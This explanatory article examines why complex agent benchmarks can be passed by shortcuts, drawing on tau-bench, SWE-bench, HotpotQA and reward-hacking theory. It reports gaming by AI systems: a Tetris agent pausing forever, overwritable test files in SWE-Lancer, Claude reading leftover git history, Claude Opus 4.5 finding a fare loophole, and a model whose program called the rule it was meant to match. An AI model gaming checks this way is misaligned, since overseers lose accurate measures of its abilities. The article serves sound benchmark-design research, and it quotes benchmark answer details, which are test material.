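# Shortcuts in complex agent benchmarks: why harder tasks can be easier to pass without solving them

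## What is a shortcut in an agent benchmark?

An agent benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring how well an AI system does work that takes many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program or handling a shop's returns. The system being tested, the *agent*, is usually a large language model with tools to search a database, run code, or exchange messages with a person or another AI system. A *grader*, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the attempt passed. Companies and researchers use the scores to compare models and judge what an agent is ready to do.

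Using a benchmark to measure an ability assumes that agents need that ability to pass its tasks. Sometimes they can instead pass by a *shortcut*, an easier method that doesn't use the ability. Complex tasks are arguably the most open to shortcuts, because a fixed check covers so little of what they require.

### One attempt, from instruction to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, and one of its tasks has all the usual parts. A customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both sums. A language model plays Mei Davis, and these wishes are its *instruction*. The agent never sees the instruction, so it has to find out what she wants by talking to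 her.

The *environment* is an invented shop whose database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent cannot open the database directly. Instead it calls *tools*, which are small functions for tasks such as looking up an order or filing a return. Seven of the tools change the records and eight do not. The agent also receives a written policy, under which a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Mei cannot have both things she wants. An agent that does the job properly looks up the order, works out the two savings, tells her, gets her confirmation and files the return.

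The conversation stops when the simulated customer sends an end signal, and the grader, here a short program, runs two checks. It compares the final database with a stored correct version, which for this task contains the return of the bottle to Mei's credit card and no other change. It also searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64", the price of the bottle and the saving from the exchange. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

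r = r_action × r_output

An attempt that fails either check therefore earns nothing. The benchmark's main score is the average reward over tasks and repeated attempts.

This calculation leaves out most of the conversation. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's policy by filing the return without asking Mei to confirm, and still receive a reward of 1. They write that the reward "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for success.

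A *trajectory* is the full record of an attempt, including every message, tool call and result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also notes that a score measures the model together with the software that runs it as an agent, so the same model can score differently in different software.

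### Checks that know one instance

The grader in Mei's task is an *exact-instance check*, which means it grades one fixed task against a single stored answer, expected final state or list of tests.

A stored answer suits questions with a short, definite answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. The grader compares text or numbers, and it can be too strict as well as too lax. Anthropic describes a grader that marked down "96.12" because the stored value was "96.124991…".

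τ-bench uses an expected final state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) sets out the logic: the benchmark's builders define a target state through a reference sequence of tool calls, and any trajectory that ends in an equivalent state passes. That is generous to agents that find their own way, but it ignores efficiency and the quality of the conversation. τ-bench can also check individual actions or what the agent communicates, but for most tasks these extras do not count towards the main reward. Newer benchmarks keep the same design. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) presents one with up to 1,000 tasks in which the agent writes an on-screen form for the user to fill in, and the grader still looks for an exact match with the final database.

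Most coding benchmarks grade agents with a fixed list of tests. The best known, SWE-bench, gives the agent a bug report from a real open-source project and the project's code from before the fix. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) recounts that SWE-bench's builders chose fixes that came with tests, and ran those tests to confirm that they failed before the fix and passed after it. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), an agent's patch succeeds only if it passes all of these tests and all the listed tests that already passed before the fix, so a partial fix counts as a failure.

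Benchmark builders have good reasons to use exact checks, which are fast and cheap and return the same result every time. To make their check fair, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran a trial agent on it, read the trajectory and rewrote the instruction until only one outcome was possible.

Checking one instance of a task can't distinguish between two methods that give the same result on it. Suppose an agent tells Mei how much she would save with a return and with an exchange, then carries out whichever request she named first. If she named the return first, the agent passes because the return saves more. If her office chair were expensive enough that the exchange saved more, the same agent would still file the return, which would be wrong. The grader tests only the original version of the task, so this agent gets the same score as one that compared the savings.

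### The definition, from stars and moons to Tetris

The idea of a shortcut is older than agent benchmarks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world ones.

In one toy example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters move the shapes around, it drops to random guessing, because it had learned to rely on the position of the shapes instead of their appearance.

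Geirhos and colleagues place this rule in a taxonomy of four nested sets, each smaller than the one before:

1. All possible decision rules, including useless ones. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" is useless, since both kinds of picture contain white pixels.
2. Rules that work on the training pictures. Some of these fail on any new picture, which is the familiar problem of overfitting.
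3. Rules that also work on new pictures of the same kind. Judging by shape works, and so does judging by position or by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller).
4. The intended solution, here judging by shape, which keeps working when positions and sizes change.

Shortcuts are the rules that are in the third set but not the fourth. An ordinary test, with fresh items from the same source as the training data, can't reveal them because every rule in the third set passes it. Detecting them requires testing under different conditions.

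*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more formal definition. An input feature is relevant if it bears on the task in the intended way. A correlation between any other input feature and the right answer is *spurious*, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decision on a spurious correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world. For example, waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so a model can sort photographs of birds by their backgrounds. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

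Both accounts depend on a decision about what the test is for. If the goal were to sort the photographs by habitat, the relevant feature would be the background, not the bird. An agent benchmark therefore needs an *intended route*, a way of completing the task that uses the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A shortcut is a way of passing the check that does not need that ability and that fails when the task is varied. An unusual method that keeps working across variations may simply be another good method.

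Geirhos and colleagues describe an agent that paused Tetris to avoid losing instead of learning to play. It stacked the pieces badly, completed no lines, and paused just before the piece that would have ended the game. If the check is "has not lost", the agent passes for as long as the game stays paused, but it would lose within seconds if pausing were disabled.

### Four things that resemble shortcuts

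*Reward hacking* means gaining score by exploiting the scoring process, or a proxy measure, instead of achieving the task's purpose. The pause in Tetris is both a shortcut and a reward hack, and Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as the result of shortcuts in a reward function. But one can occur without the other. The star-and-moon network took a shortcut without reward hacking, because it exploited a pattern in the pictures and left the scoring alone. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang reports that a coding benchmark called SWE-Lancer stored its test files where an agent could overwrite them and so pass every test. Overwriting the tests is a reward hack, but varying the coding task would not expose it, since the overwritten tests would pass whatever the task was. A *held-out test*, which checks the same task but is hidden from the agent, would expose it.

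*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, or in what the model can look up during the test. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of changes to a code project) left by earlier attempts. Using such material instead of doing the work is a shortcut, but a model can also have seen an answer without relying on it.

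An honest error is an attempt at the intended route that goes wrong. In one τ-bench task, the customer wants a less bright lamp, preferably one with a mains adapter. The agent picks the wrong lamp from a complicated inventory, the simulated customer agrees without checking, and the attempt fails. Honest errors can also pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) shows a patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, that passes the benchmark's tests but does not raise an error that the developers' own fix raises, in a case the tests did not cover. This is an *unearned pass*, an attempt that the grader counts as a success although the agent did not solve the task by an acceptable route. An unearned pass does not require a shortcut.

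The hardest case to classify is a solution nobody foresaw. In one task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a distressed customer wants to move a flight on a basic economy ticket. The airline does not allow changes to such tickets, and the benchmark expects the agent to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy lets any passenger change cabin, so it proposed upgrading the ticket first and then moving the flight. The grader marked this as a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution legitimate, but says that clever paths around constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The company's safety report on the model, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the move a loophole and adds that the behaviour disappeared once the policy stated that its intent was to prevent any path to a change. Whether the solution was legitimate therefore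 depends on the purpose of the airline's rule, which the original wording did not make clear. It was not a shortcut in either case, because the model lost points for it.

### Shortcuts without intent

An agent can take a shortcut without intending to cheat. The star-and-moon network had three layers and no concept of being tested, and nothing in its training pictures showed that shape mattered and position did not. ddkang reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule from animal psychology and advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result just as well. The same caution applies to crediting it with an intent to cheat.

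An agent may learn a shortcut in training, as the star-and-moon network did, and then bring it to every later test. Or it may find one during the test itself. Claude found the old git history this way, and the Tetris program found the pause by searching ahead through possible button presses.

Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether a benchmark contains a shortcut, whether agents use it, and whether the score is misleading as a result. The first depends only on the benchmark. SWE-Lancer's exposed test files were a shortcut even if no agent ever opened them. The second depends on the agents' trajectories, and the usual measure is the *exploit rate*, the share of attempts in which an evaluator recorded the agent using a shortcut of a listed kind. The third depends on how many passes were unearned and whether they change the conclusion people draw from the score. An agent may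 try a shortcut and still fail, or use one on a task it could have solved properly.

### What "complex" can mean

*Task complexity* covers several quantities, and a task can be high in one and low in another.

- **Steps**: how many actions the agent must take. In τ-bench's retail tasks, agents did worse when the right outcome needed more changes to the database.
- **Interacting parts**: how many files, records or systems bear on each other. SWE-bench hands over a whole code project where older tests asked for a single function.
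- **Participants**: how many people or agents act. In the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, the customer can operate tools as well as the agent. Some tasks with several participants aim to measure *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend and to use it.
- **Constraints**: how many rules a solution must respect. The airline policy in τ-bench has more special cases than the retail policy, with baggage allowances that vary by membership tier and cabin.

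Difficulty differs from complexity, since a one-step problem can defeat every agent. Different kinds of complexity may also affect shortcuts differently. Yao and colleagues tested agents without giving them the policy. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o, the strongest model they tried, fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that most of its passes came from common sense and few from the rule-following that the benchmark was built to test. On the airline tasks, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The extra rules there made guessing harder, whereas the argument from complexity would predict that they make it easier.

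## Why would a more complex task leave more room for shortcuts?

Let A be the set of outcomes that a benchmark's check accepts, and S the set of outcomes that its builders want. A shortcut exists if A contains an outcome outside S. It is attractive if the easiest such outcome takes the agent less work than the easiest outcome in S. An agent can also reach an outcome in A but outside S through an honest error, so this definition covers only whether a shortcut is available, not what any agent did with it.

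An outcome here has to include how the agent got there, because an agent that files whichever request Mei Davis names first can leave the same database as one that compares the savings. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use websites based on first-person video, tests for shortcuts by removing the video and checking whether the remaining inputs identify an outcome that would be right whatever the video had shown. If G_h is the set of right outcomes when the missing input is h, a shortcut exists when the remaining inputs identify an outcome that belongs to every G_h.

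In software repair, far more patches can pass a project's tests than actually fix the bug. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied two systems that generate many small patches and run each one against the tests, using 69 bugs from eight open-source projects. In most projects, wrong patches that passed every test outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. When the systems could generate a wider range of patches, that range included correct patches for more bugs, but the systems often found correct patches for fewer. They had more candidates to test and were more likely to find a wrong patch that passed before reaching a correct one. The exception was PHP, which had about ten times as many tests as any other project and where wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones only by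 tens to one.

### What a shortcut costs

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a grading rule fails because an agent can substitute something easier for the intended effort. In their model, the evaluator sees only measured features, such as a test score, and the agent divides a limited amount of effort among actions that raise them. Suppose the agent can replace one unit of the intended effort with less than one unit of some other effort without lowering any feature. Then no rule that rewards higher features will get a score-maximising agent to put anything into the intended effort, because the swap always frees effort that can raise the score further. They also prove that if no such swap exists, some weighting of the features makes the intended effort the best choice.

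Real agents do not choose the easiest route so carefully. During a test, a route might be easier because it takes fewer steps or is less likely to fail. During training, ease is closer to how readily a model learns a rule. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to learn a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the relevant pattern, or when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

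### Three ways the gap could widen

The percentages in this part are illustrative and come from no benchmark.

Making a task more complex can add work to the intended solution without making a passing answer any harder to produce by a shortcut. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and needs every step to be right, completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a fifty-step task about 8% of the time. If the grader checks only a final number, and a guess is right 10% of the time, the agent is more likely to pass the fifty-step task by guessing than by doing the work, though this isn't true of the ten-step task.

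*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) reports an observed shortcut that takes the same effort however complex the task is. One language model turned the eligibility criteria for a clinical trial into a formal rule. A second model read the same criteria, without seeing the rule's thresholds, and wrote a program to apply them. Verification software then checked that the program and the rule always gave the same result. In one case the second model's program called the first model's rule, so the two agreed automatically. That call takes one line whether the trial has two criteria or twenty. However, this shortcut appeared only once across four pairings of models, each tested on 96 documents, and the model that wrote it was the weakest one tried in that role.

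The number of interactions can also grow faster than the number of tests. A system with n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs of parts, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 40 parts make 780. If the builders write two tests for each part, and each test covers a different pair, the tests cover 44% of the pairs in the smaller system but only 10% in the larger one.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this count into a theorem about agents with T tools. They assume that a fixed share α of the pairs of tools interact, and that each interaction adds a quality of the work that needs its own check. The number of qualities is then at least

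T + αT(T−1)/2

If every check uses at least some fixed amount of the evaluation budget, and that budget grows more slowly than T², the share of qualities the evaluator covers falls towards zero as T grows. Wang and Huang expect budgets to fall short because each new tool takes about the same work to connect, but more work than the last to test against all the existing tools. They also prove, under standard economic assumptions, that an agent driven even partly by its score puts too little effort into the qualities nobody checks.

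Most of this argument depends on the share α staying fixed. Engineers often build large systems in modules so that most parts don't interact. If each of 40 parts interacts with only three others, there are 60 interacting pairs, and the 80 tests could cover them all. Wang and Huang also acknowledge that the number of qualities depends on how an analyst divides up the work, and that effort on a checked quality can improve an unchecked one.

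They are less convincing on graders that judge the whole result at once. They object that even an elaborate grader gives the agent only one dimension of feedback if it returns a single score. But if a pass requires forty conditions to hold, that score depends on all forty. Their theory predicts that the same model with more tools should do worse on qualities that nobody grades, but they leave testing this to future work.

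Some evidence suggests that the effort of checking a solution depends on how much of its surroundings the check must cover, not on the size of the solution. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), where models must fix software bugs and prove the fixes correct, the same one-line fix took 3.5 seconds to verify against a specification of the changed object alone and 19.9 seconds against one that also covered more of the surrounding program. The fuller specification was harder to write, but also harder to satisfy without fixing the bug.

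More components also mean more places for an answer to leak. If each of m components leaks with chance p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1−p)^m

If each component independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% for five components and 64% for fifty. This matters when one leak is enough to pass, as it was in SWE-Lancer, where agents could overwrite the test files. If the agent needs a leak in every component, the chance is about three in a billion for five components and smaller still for fifty. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) points out that a few of the facts in a search question may be enough to identify the answer, so a question can be exposed even when its facts look well linked.

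### A meeting with two free slots

Suppose an agent has to schedule a meeting for three colleagues. Their shared calendar shows two free slots, Tuesday at 10 and Thursday at 3. One colleague wants to keep Thursday afternoon clear but will only mention it if the agent asks. The benchmark's builders want to measure whether the agent can find out what people prefer and act on it, but the grader only compares the booking with one stored slot, Tuesday at 10. An agent that picks a free slot at random without talking to anyone passes half the time.

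If the task adds three more colleagues, each with their own preferences, an agent that does the job properly has to consult twice as many people and reconcile more preferences. An agent that guesses still passes half the time, because the calendar still has two free slots.

The builders can fix this by varying the preferences. Suppose they write five versions of the task, flip a coin to choose the correct slot in each, and require the agent to pass all five. An agent that guesses at random would pass with probability (1/2)^5, or about 3%. The balance between slots matters as much as the number of versions, because if Tuesday were correct in all five, an agent that always took the earliest slot would pass every one.

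The test from *EgoUseBench* would not flag the original meeting task. Without the conversations, neither slot is right under every possible set of preferences, so no outcome belongs to every G_h. The test detects only shortcuts that always work, so it misses ones that work half the time.

*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) varied the participants but kept the task and the success criterion the same. In eighteen customer-service tasks, the agent had direct access to everything it needed, access through one known intermediary, or access through six people with separate roles whose abilities it had to discover. All four models did worse with the six people, but the drop was statistically clear for only two. With the six people, the best model succeeded 65% of the time, 11 percentage points less than with the single intermediary.

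Spreading a task across more people can make it harder while the check stays fixed, as the argument assumes. But if a blind guess had worked well on these tasks, the scores should have fallen less. Some of the drop may also come from the simulated participants, since Hsu and Lu could not separate the effect of the agent's poor questions from that of their inaccurate replies.

### When is a proxy impossible to game?

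The most general result on gaming an imperfect score comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying to increase a numerical reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what the agent optimises. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the total reward it can expect. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

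J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

In other words, moving from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe because it never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the second plan is worth twice as much.

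In a larger house, the proxy can safely omit only a smaller share of the rooms. With forty equally valuable rooms, it can still leave out one, but not two, because cleaning the two omitted rooms would be worth more than cleaning one rewarded room, and the proxy would rank the one rewarded room higher. Those two rooms are only 5% of the large house, whereas the proxy could safely omit a third of the small one.

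Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers an agent that can use any policy, including policies that choose actions at random. For such an agent, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value.

The proof is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies, one that is best on both measures and one that is worst on both, and then follow the chosen policy throughout. By changing the coin's weight, the agent can reach every level of reward in between, so any other policy matches one weight on the true reward and one on the proxy. If those weights differ, a coin weighted halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one measure and lower on the other, which makes the pair hackable. If the proxy is unhackable, the two weights must therefore be equal for every policy,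 so both measures rank all policies the same way.

For policies that depend only on the current state, the proof instead uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the best.

The main theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues prove in a second theorem that some useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this second theorem, which fails in the special case where the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. A leaderboard that compares twenty fixed agents is arguably such a list, so the main theorem does not rule out a sound ranking of them. But the second theorem does not show that any particular benchmark's check is one of the safe proxies.

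Both theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The definition is also very strict, because a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if the difference is tiny and no agent would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to an ordinary base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy earned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict.

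The theorem also has no term for complexity, so it applies equally to a toy problem with a few states and to a huge simulated office. It is good evidence that imperfect checks can nearly always be gamed in principle, but it provides no evidence that the checks on complex tasks are worse.

### Forces in the other direction

A complex task can have more checks. *CompMat-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on computational materials science, has 1,191 checks for 94 tasks, or about 13 per task, and an agent must pass every check on a task to pass it. If an agent guessed and had an even chance of passing each of 13 independent checks, it would pass the task about once in 8,000 attempts. Only 9% of the checks require an exact match. Most of the others accept a range of values or any equivalent setting.

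The checks have to cover the right behavior. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), a model wrote tests for small programs as it was given more and more of their written rules. When it had only one rule, about normal use, the tests caught no bugs. They caught every bug only when the model had the full list, because the rules about errors and invalid inputs usually came last.

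An added check can also reject good work. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that use computers, had 18 checks that required an exact match to text the agents had no way to read. The agents passed these checks 0.7% of the time, compared with 38% for the other checks in the same rounds.

When steps are linked, honest work can take less time than shortcuts. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a student who can study, cheat on a test, or copy homework. Suppose an hour of cheating raises the test score by 3 points, an hour of copying raises the homework score by 3, and an hour of studying raises both by 2. A shortcut is the faster way to raise either score alone. But matching the effect of one hour of study on both scores takes 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. With suitable weights on the two scores, studying is the best use of the student's time.

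*CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 420 web-browsing tasks with links of this kind. Reviewers kept a proposed task only if the agent had to gather information on one website for use on another, instead of finding it in the instructions. An agent that skips an early website may therefore lack information it needs later. The grader also checks the agent's response for the results of individual steps. The best of eight systems completed 8.0% of the tasks, which suggests that none of the systems found a shortcut that worked widely, although CAP may still contain shortcuts.

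Shortcuts may also be harder to find in a large environment. If one file out of ten contains the answer, an agent that opens files in random order will need 5.5 attempts on average. If one file out of a thousand contains it, the agent will need about 500, which may well be more work than the task itself. Size gives little protection against an agent that can search the text of every file at once, or one that has practised in the same environment thousands of times.

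Given these objections, a more complex task leaves more room for shortcuts only under certain conditions. Extra steps, parts or participants make a shortcut more attractive if the check stays the same and the easiest passing output takes no more work than before. They create more shortcuts if the number of interactions grows faster than the number of tests covering them, or if a leak in any one place reveals the graded result. Shortcuts should become rarer if each new demand also changes what the grader will accept. Experiments on longer and harder tasks can test this prediction.

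The extra airline rules in τ-bench are probably an example of this, since an agent that ignores them will often leave the database in the wrong final state.

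## Can a question that needs several facts be answered from one?

Multi-hop question answering is a simple example of a task that becomes more complex while its check stays the same. The questions are meant to need two or more facts, often from different documents, but the grader still compares one short answer with a stored one. If a model can get the answer from a single fact, the other facts add nothing to the test.

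### Disconnected reasoning

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, studied HotpotQA, a set of about 113,000 questions of this kind. In the version they used, a model receives a question and ten paragraphs. Two of these, the supporting paragraphs, contain the facts needed to answer the question.

One of their examples is a question about which country became independent when the cold war started. The intended route is to find the paragraph that dates the start of the cold war to 1947, and then the paragraph about a country that became independent that year, India. But only one paragraph mentions a country becoming independent at a particular time, so a model can answer "India" without finding out when the cold war started.

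Trivedi and colleagues call this *disconnected reasoning*. A model reasons this way if it looks at separate parts of the evidence, none of which contains every supporting fact, and simply combines the results. Their test for it, the DiRe probe, works like this when there are two supporting paragraphs:

1. Remove the first supporting paragraph, run the model on the other nine, and record its answer and how confident it is.
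2. Put that paragraph back, remove the second one, and run the model again.
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence and grade it as usual.
4. Compare this grade with the model's grade on the original question, and take the lower of the two. This stops the model from getting credit on the probe for a question it normally gets wrong.

The model never sees both facts together, so the probe score estimates the score it can get without combining them. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the rest of its ordinary score to reasoning over several facts.

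With n supporting facts, there are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to split them into two groups, so three facts give three splits and five facts give fifteen. The probe tries every split and keeps the best result, because a model might properly combine two facts out of three and pick up the third separately. This makes it hard to compare questions that need different numbers of facts, since the best of fifteen tries is more likely to be right by luck than the best of three.

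XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an F1 score of 71.9 out of 100 on HotpotQA's answers. F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the stored one. Subtracting the probe score left only 17.5 points. A much simpler neural network scored only 60.2 but had about the same number of points left after the subtraction. On a stricter measure that also required identifying the supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the simpler network by 14 points, but only 3 of those came from combining facts.

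Trivedi and colleagues also trained a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time and so could not combine facts. It scored 67.4, less than five points below the full model. This is strong evidence that HotpotQA contained a shortcut.

The probe is weaker evidence that the full model relied on the shortcut. Suppose a model properly checks the date of the cold war whenever it can. If the paragraph with that date is removed and the model must still answer, India is the best guess left, so this model would pass the probe too. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the probe unfairly penalises a model that already knows the missing fact and correctly connects it to the other one.

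Their revised dataset partly addresses this by letting the model report that a fact is missing. Each question comes in three versions with nine paragraphs each. One version lacks an irrelevant paragraph, and the other two each lack a supporting one. The model scores zero unless it correctly judges whether it has enough information in all three. When they trained XLNet to do as well as possible without combining facts, it scored 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the revised ones. Ordinary scores also dropped on the revised dataset. Having to pass three versions does not explain that drop, because ordinary scores barely fell when all three versions lacked only an irrelevant paragraph.

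*Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) found similar results for other models trained on HotpotQA. BERT, another early language model, scored 74.2 on the answers and 47.5 on the probe. The paper's training method lowered BERT's probe score to 45.5 with almost no loss of accuracy, but it raised the probe score of a model called DFGN from 44.5 to 48.3.

These figures are dated because they come from small models that trained on HotpotQA and had to pick most of their answers out of the text. Zhang (2026) reports in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* that models that reason at length before answering do as well when many irrelevant documents are added as they do with only the documents they need. That suggests current models can find and combine the right facts. However, the test added irrelevant documents rather than removing a necessary one, so it doesn't show how often these models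 could have answered from one fact.

Recent papers still use the idea behind DiRe, though its numbers are dated. *FactCG* (2025) runs a similar test on models that check claims against documents by deleting one of the sentences that a claim depends on. The reviewers of *Omanic* (2026), a set of multi-hop questions, try to reach each answer without the intermediate steps.

### The cheapest route to an answer

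HotpotQA gives the model ten paragraphs, whereas a web-search agent has to find its own evidence. People who write questions for such agents often start from a graph of linked facts and assume that a bigger graph makes a harder question. *FORT-Searcher* presents a theory of why this assumption can fail and a method for writing questions that are harder to shortcut.

In this theory, a question is a set C of constraints, or clues, that only one answer fits. For any subset P of the clues, Ans(P) is the set of candidates that fit every clue in P. If Ans(P) contains only the right answer, P is an *identifying subset*. The full set C is always an identifying subset, but a much smaller subset may be one too.

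A valid route for P is a series of searches that finds evidence that the answer fits every clue in P. Each search may use only names and values that are in the question or in earlier results. An agent can't search for an adviser's other students, for example, until it knows who the adviser is. Let Q(P) be the number of searches in the shortest valid route for P. The cheapest identifying route then has length

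Q* = min Q(P), taken over all identifying subsets P

Now consider agents that have no prior knowledge of the subject and never guess. Let D be the lowest average number of searches with which any such agent can answer the question. The main proposition is that

D ≥ Q*

In the proof, an agent may answer only once its evidence confirms some identifying subset, and it can make only searches that are possible at the time. Its searches therefore form a valid route for that subset, and no valid route for any identifying subset is shorter than Q*. So every successful attempt takes at least Q* searches, and the average is also at least Q*.

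Q* is a minimum, and D can be higher because an agent may have to explore before it finds the shortest route. The formula doesn't include the size of the graph behind the question, so a question built from fifty facts requires only one search if that search can confirm an identifying subset.

Two other quantities show what makes the cheapest route longer. M(P) is the number of searches needed to collect the evidence for P if their order did not matter, and dep(P) is the length of the shortest chain of searches that must happen in sequence. A route for P has to be at least as long as both:

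Q(P) ≥ max(M(P), dep(P))

A question therefore forces a long search only if every subset of its facts that is enough to identify the answer has evidence that is spread over many sources or can be reached only through a long chain of steps.

### Five clues, one of which is enough

Suppose a question gives five clues about a composer. The composer and the numbers are invented.

1. She studied in a city on the Danube (400 composers fit).
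2. Her teacher also taught a famous conductor (30 fit).
3. She wrote a piece for the opening of a bridge (12 fit).
4. She later ran a music school (90 fit).
5. Her first opera had its premiere in a disused tram depot in 1931 (1 fits).

The question writer expects an agent to work out who taught the conductor, list that teacher's other students and check each one against the remaining clues, which might take ten searches. But the agent can start by searching for the premiere in the tram depot. If the first result names the composer, Q* is 1.

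A sixth clue about her brother would not make the question harder, because the fifth would still identify her. Adding a clue to a question that already has a unique answer can never raise Q*. Every subset of clues that identified the answer before still does, and any name in the new clue may allow a quicker search.

Loosening the fifth clue does help. If the clue is only that the premiere was not in a theatre, perhaps 25 composers fit. If an agent then needs at least three clues to identify the composer, and each search can confirm only one, Q* is at least 3.

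Searching for the tram depot is still competent searching. It is a shortcut only if the benchmark's builders want to measure long searches.

The builders of BrowseComp, a widely used set of 1,266 web-search questions, guarded against very short routes to the answer. According to *LakeQA* (2026), they started from a known answer, added clues until only that answer fit, and then checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal it. They added criteria to any question that another person could answer within ten minutes. Extra criteria can send a searcher down more false trails, but they don't lengthen the shortest route unless the original clues also change. *Table-as-Search* (2026) also uses the number of clues to sort search questions into five levels of difficulty. The composer question would rank as harder with six clues than with five, although one search answers both versions.

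### Four ways a long search becomes short

*FORT-Searcher* identifies four risks and gives a real attempt by a search agent as an example of each.

One clue may be enough to identify the answer by itself, as in the composer question. In the real example, an agent had to find the year that satisfied four conditions, including the signing of a refugee convention and a grappling match in South America. It searched for only one of them, the first regular colour programming on American television. The results pointed to June 1951, and 1951 was the correct answer.

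Several clues may be on the same page, which lowers M(P). One question described a Pacific holding company by its history, its founder's hospitality career and its origins in Apia, the Samoan capital. The agent's first search returned a snippet that mentioned Grey Investment Group, its tourism business and its assets across the Pacific.

The question may contain a name, number or phrase that the agent can search for directly, which lowers dep(P). For example, one long question about a Canadian union leader included clues about a lake's evaporation rate and a pickleball player with the same name. It also included the leader's remark that people in the province wanted to work, not protest. The agent put that remark into a search and found Jack Munro's name in the results.

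Finally, the agent may already know the answer. One question led from a coastal town to a Roman conqueror, a naval battle and the death of a legendary queen. The agent suggested Cleopatra before it had searched, and it included her name in a later search. Such prior knowledge doesn't change Q*, which is defined for an agent that has none, but it reduces the number of searches this agent needs.

Prior knowledge seems to matter a great deal on BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that six models without search tools answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of BrowseComp questions, counting a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. The models had not necessarily seen the questions in training, since broad knowledge of the world could be enough to answer them.

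To prevent models from answering from memory, the same researchers wrote 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model they tested answered fewer than 2% of them. With tools, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed a similar amount of effort on both sets, so the new questions do not seem harder to research. The drop is good evidence that memory contributed to the BrowseComp scores.

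In another experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* let agents search a fixed library of documents after removing everything that supported the right answers. The agents answered 6.2% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 26.1% when they could not search. The paper takes this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. But the library still held documents that looked relevant and were not, and these may have misled agents that would otherwise have been right.

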